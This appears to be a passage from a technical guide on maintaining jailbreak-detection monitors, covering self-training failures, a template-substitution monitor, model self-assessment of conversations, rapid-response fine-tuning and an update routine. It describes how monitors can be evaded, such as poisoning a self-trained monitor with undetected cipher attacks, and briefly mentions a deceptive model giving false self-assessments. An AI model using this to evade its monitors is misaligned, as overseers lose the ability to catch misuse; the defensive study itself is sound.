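Self-training works when the monitor already catches most of what is new. If it catches 98 of 100 attacks that use a slightly changed persona, it adds 98 correct labels and two wrong ones to its training data, and the next version should handle the persona well. But if it catches only 10 of 100 attacks written in a new cipher, the other 90 enter the training data labeled as harmless, and the next version may learn to treat attacks in that cipher as harmless. An attacker who understood this could send many such attacks to train the monitor to allow them.

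Piet and colleagues looked for conditions in which self-training fails. These are miss rates at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Setting | Never retrained | Retrained on correct labels | Retrained on own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of starting data, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week of starting data, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| One week of starting data, monthly retraining | 2.0% | 0.2% | 3.3% |
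| One week of starting data, retraining every two months | 2.0% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Smaller model (TinyLlama), one month, weekly | 6.5% | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Llama with only its final layer trained, one month, weekly | 3.6% | 0.1% | 4.4% |

With correct labels, every version missed at most 0.3% of jailbreaks. With its own labels, the monitor did well only in the first row, and in four of the other five it missed more jailbreaks than the never-retrained monitor. The researchers ran every setting except the first only once, and the never-retrained monitor's results varied by about two points between runs, so small differences in the table may be chance. The gap between correct labels and the monitor's own is more convincing because it appears in all five of the weaker settings.

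Retraining only on the half of each week's data that the monitor was least sure about, to save money, also made the monitor worse, with a miss rate of 2.2% instead of 0.2%. The monitor's labels are most likely to be wrong on those examples.

False alarms could be a bigger problem in real traffic than in this dataset, where about one prompt in six is a jailbreak. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack and the monitor wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless prompts as attacks, a million prompts would yield about 100 correctly labelled attacks and 1,000 false alarms. Training on those labels would teach the monitor to repeat its false alarms, which might come mostly from one group of users, such as Swahili speakers.

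A team that uses self-training should therefore keep a test set labelled only by people and test every new version of the monitor on it. If the monitor labelled the test data, an attack it missed would count as a harmless prompt it correctly allowed. The team also needs a second way to find attacks, one that doesn't miss the same ones as the monitor.

### A monitor that tests what a prompt can do

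The unsupervised monitor that Piet and colleagues built needs no labelled attacks. It is also not an anomaly detector, because it ignores how unusual a prompt looks and tests whether the prompt works as a jailbreak. It has three steps:

1. A moderation tool checks the model's response, and the monitor continues only if the response looks harmful.
2. A language model separates the prompt into the harmful request and the template around it.
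3. The monitor puts ten other harmful requests into the template, sends them to a small language model, and counts how many categories of harm appear in the answers. Five or more categories count as a jailbreak.

Counting categories instead of harmful answers keeps the monitor from mistaking a prompt with one harmful request for a general-purpose jailbreak. Suppose a user asks for a violent story in a long prompt, and the small model ignores the substituted requests and writes ten violent stories. All ten answers are harmful, but they cover only one category, so the monitor doesn't treat the prompt as a general-purpose jailbreak. If the answers cover violence, self-harm, harassment and several other categories, the template has probably jailbroken the model.

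The 4.1% miss rate covers only jailbreaks that produced a harmful response. The monitor missed 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts, but many of those misses matter less because the model refused or the request was mild. A more serious limitation is that the monitor acts only after the model has produced a harmful answer. It also misses jailbreaks written for a single request, because they fail when the monitor substitutes a different request.

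Its advantage appears on attack families absent from the dataset. The researchers tested both monitors on GCG and on AutoDAN, another method that generates jailbreaks automatically:

| Attack | Prompts | Caught by the self-trained monitor | Caught by the unsupervised monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 1,600 | 9% | 40% |
| GCG | 1,200 | 12% | 59% |

The self-trained monitor, which missed only 0.2% of jailbreaks in the dated test, missed about nine in ten of these. The prompts came from only 32 AutoDAN strings and 24 GCG strings, so the percentages are less certain than the number of prompts suggests, but the differences are large.

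The unsupervised monitor is slow and catches fewer familiar attacks, so it is more useful for finding new training examples than for blocking attacks. It caught about three quarters of the harmful jailbreaks that the self-trained monitor had missed in the dataset. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to surface possible new attacks for human analysts, who could then add the real ones to the training data. This would correctly label some attacks that self-training would otherwise record as harmless.

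### Asking the model about its own conversation

Anthropic uses another method to find attacks that its classifiers miss. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. The system adds a short instruction, and Claude returns a brief assessment of whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, the priority for human review, and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence reason. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the assessment adds little computation, under 2% according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method.

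At a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as possibly harmful, and 94% of those it had marked as high priority. The stronger classifier is a language model working from written instructions, so the 78% measures agreement with that classifier and may differ from recall on real misuse. If the stronger classifier finds 80% of misuse and self-assessment finds nothing beyond that, self-assessment finds about 62% (0.80 × 0.78). Any real misuse that only self-assessment flagged would count as a false positive in this comparison.

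Actual use provides more direct evidence. Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that since June 2026 self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, and has helped improve Anthropic's other classifiers. In one case, according to 凤凰网, a single customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations related to child abuse, and Anthropic reported the case to the US clearing house for such cases. In another, a group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to automate romance and investment scams. These cases show that self-assessment finds some misuse that classifiers miss, but they don't show how much misuse both methods miss.

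It is much less effective when used to block immediately. 凤凰网 reports that blocking on the assessment reduced attackers' success only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see what triggered a block and try again. Anthropic instead collects the flags, groups them by organisation each night, and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to its safety team.

Grouping by account also makes a 1% false-positive rate much more manageable. Suppose the team reviews any account with at least five flags in a day. An innocent account with 100 conversations that day gets one false flag on average, and has about a 0.3% chance of reaching five if the errors are independent. An account with ten harmful conversations, each with a 78% chance of being flagged, has about a 99% chance of reaching five. But errors within an account are often related, so a security company that asks many alarming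 but legitimate questions could easily reach five.

Self-assessment also did well on harms missing from its training examples. Fable 5 learned the task from assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. 凤凰网 reports that when the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud, recall on those harms hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% to 90% or higher. Fable 5 had already learned to recognise fraud from the rest of its training, so the assessment examples may have taught it mainly how to report what it recognised. A small classifier trained from scratch would not have learned this beforehand. The same article reports that recall rose with model size, from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest.

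A model that learns to assess itself from a stronger model's assessments may also learn the stronger model's mistakes. If the same stronger model labelled the data for a team's classifier, the classifier and the self-assessment could miss the same attacks, and adding self-assessment would help less than expected. A model that deceives its users could also give a deceptive self-assessment, though this matters more for detecting misbehaviour by the model than for detecting misuse by people.

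### Adapting from a few examples

When a team first finds a new attack, it may have only one or two examples. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) showed that this can be enough to block closely related attacks. They gave a language model one successful jailbreak and asked it to summarise the strategy, then write similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests. They made 1,000 attempts for each of six strategies and used the results, along with harmless prompts, to fine-tune Llama Guard 2.

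Afterwards, attacks using the same strategies succeeded 99.6% less often, and attacks using new variants of them succeeded 93.6% less often. Averaged over both kinds of test, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time when the researchers trained on the 1,000 generated attempts, compared with about 12% when they repeated the one example instead. They adjusted the classifier's threshold to keep its refusal rate the same as before, so the improvement didn't come from blocking more requests overall.

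The new variants were fairly close to the originals. The monitor had trained on harmful requests written in ASCII codes or a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet, and the new variant used Morse code. The PAIR attack's variant added misspellings and random characters, which the training version of another attack, ReNeLLM, could also contain. The 93.6% therefore measures how well the monitor adapts to new variants within a family, and is little evidence of how well it would handle a new family.

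Peng and colleagues also tested a faster method that requires no retraining. It shows the classifier the five known attacks or generated variants most similar to the new prompt. This method held up better on new variants than text-matching rules did, but fine-tuning gave the lowest attack success overall.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, applied a similar idea to the chat model itself. Their system stores harmful requests with safe replies, and adds the four most similar pairs to the model's instructions whenever a user sends a prompt. To defend against a new attack, the developer adds examples of it to the store. The researchers began with 50,000 plain harmful requests and added 100 examples of each new attack. These are average success rates over three models:

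| New attack | No defence | Fixed set of safe examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into Marathi | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Skeleton Key, which asks for a warning in place of a refusal | 53.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| ReNeLLM | 58.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |

Examples of the attack clearly seem useful against Skeleton Key, although the attack still succeeded 32.6% of the time on one of the three models. Against the other two attacks, a fixed set of examples provided most of the benefit. Retrieval raised the time for a standard test from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds. The models kept roughly the same average scores on maths and general knowledge, but those tests don't measure whether the models became more likely to refuse harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

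A team could use retrieval as a patch on the day it finds an attack, and retrain its monitor within the week. Both require someone to find the attack first. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it paid outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks, ran a bug bounty, and had prepared several kinds of rapid response. Even a very fast response comes after an attack has succeeded once, so Peng and colleagues warn that relying on rapid response alone may be inadequate when a single harmful output can do substantial damage.

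### An update routine

The order of an update matters because a new family is unfamiliar to the monitor only once. Suppose that users report 20 successful attacks that hide harmful requests in crossword clues. The team can handle them in six steps:

1. **Score the family before training on it.** The 20 reports can't measure recall, because the monitor missed all of them by definition. The team has red-teamers write 200 more attacks with the technique, without checking them against the monitor. At its usual threshold, the monitor catches 70 of them, or 35%.
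2. **Record the result.** The record includes the monitor's version, its false-positive rate, the number of attacks and how the team found the technique. After several years, these records will give better evidence about new families than any held-out test, because attackers really did invent the techniques after the monitor's training.
3. **Add the family to training.** The team keeps 50 of the 200 attacks for testing and makes sure that none of their requests appear in the training data. It generates variants of the other 150 and adds harmless crosswords, so that the monitor doesn't simply learn to flag crosswords.
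4. **Retrain and reset the threshold** on recent harmless traffic.
5. **Recheck every old family and the false-positive rate**, including the rate for each language and main type of use.
6. **Release the monitor** if the results are good enough.

Suppose step 5 gives these results, with a false-positive rate of 1% both times:

| Family | Share of attacks | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|
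| Role-play | 40% | 95% | 95% |
| Persuasion | 30% | 93% | 84% |
| Obfuscation | 17% | 94% | 95% |
| Prompt injection | 10% | 96% | 96% |
| Crosswords | 3% | 35% | 92% |

The update fixed the crossword problem but lowered recall on persuasion attacks, which are ten times as common, so overall recall fell from 92.5% to 91.7%. The team shouldn't release this version unless crossword attacks are much more dangerous than persuasion attacks. Anthropic notes that there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, so the team should write down how much weight it gives each type of attack before it sees the results.

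The team could add more persuasion attacks and harmless persuasive writing to the training data, then retrain the monitor. Or it could leave the old monitor alone and run a small crossword classifier beside it. If that raised recall on crosswords to 92%, overall recall would be 94.2%. The small classifier would also raise false alarms, perhaps on another 0.1% of harmless traffic, and a team that added a classifier for every new attack would soon use up its false-alarm budget.

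Once a version passes, the team can run it on live traffic before letting it block anything, as Cunningham and colleagues did for a month. For an urgent fix, a few hours may have to be enough. The team should keep the previous version ready in case the new one starts flagging a group of users that the checks left out.
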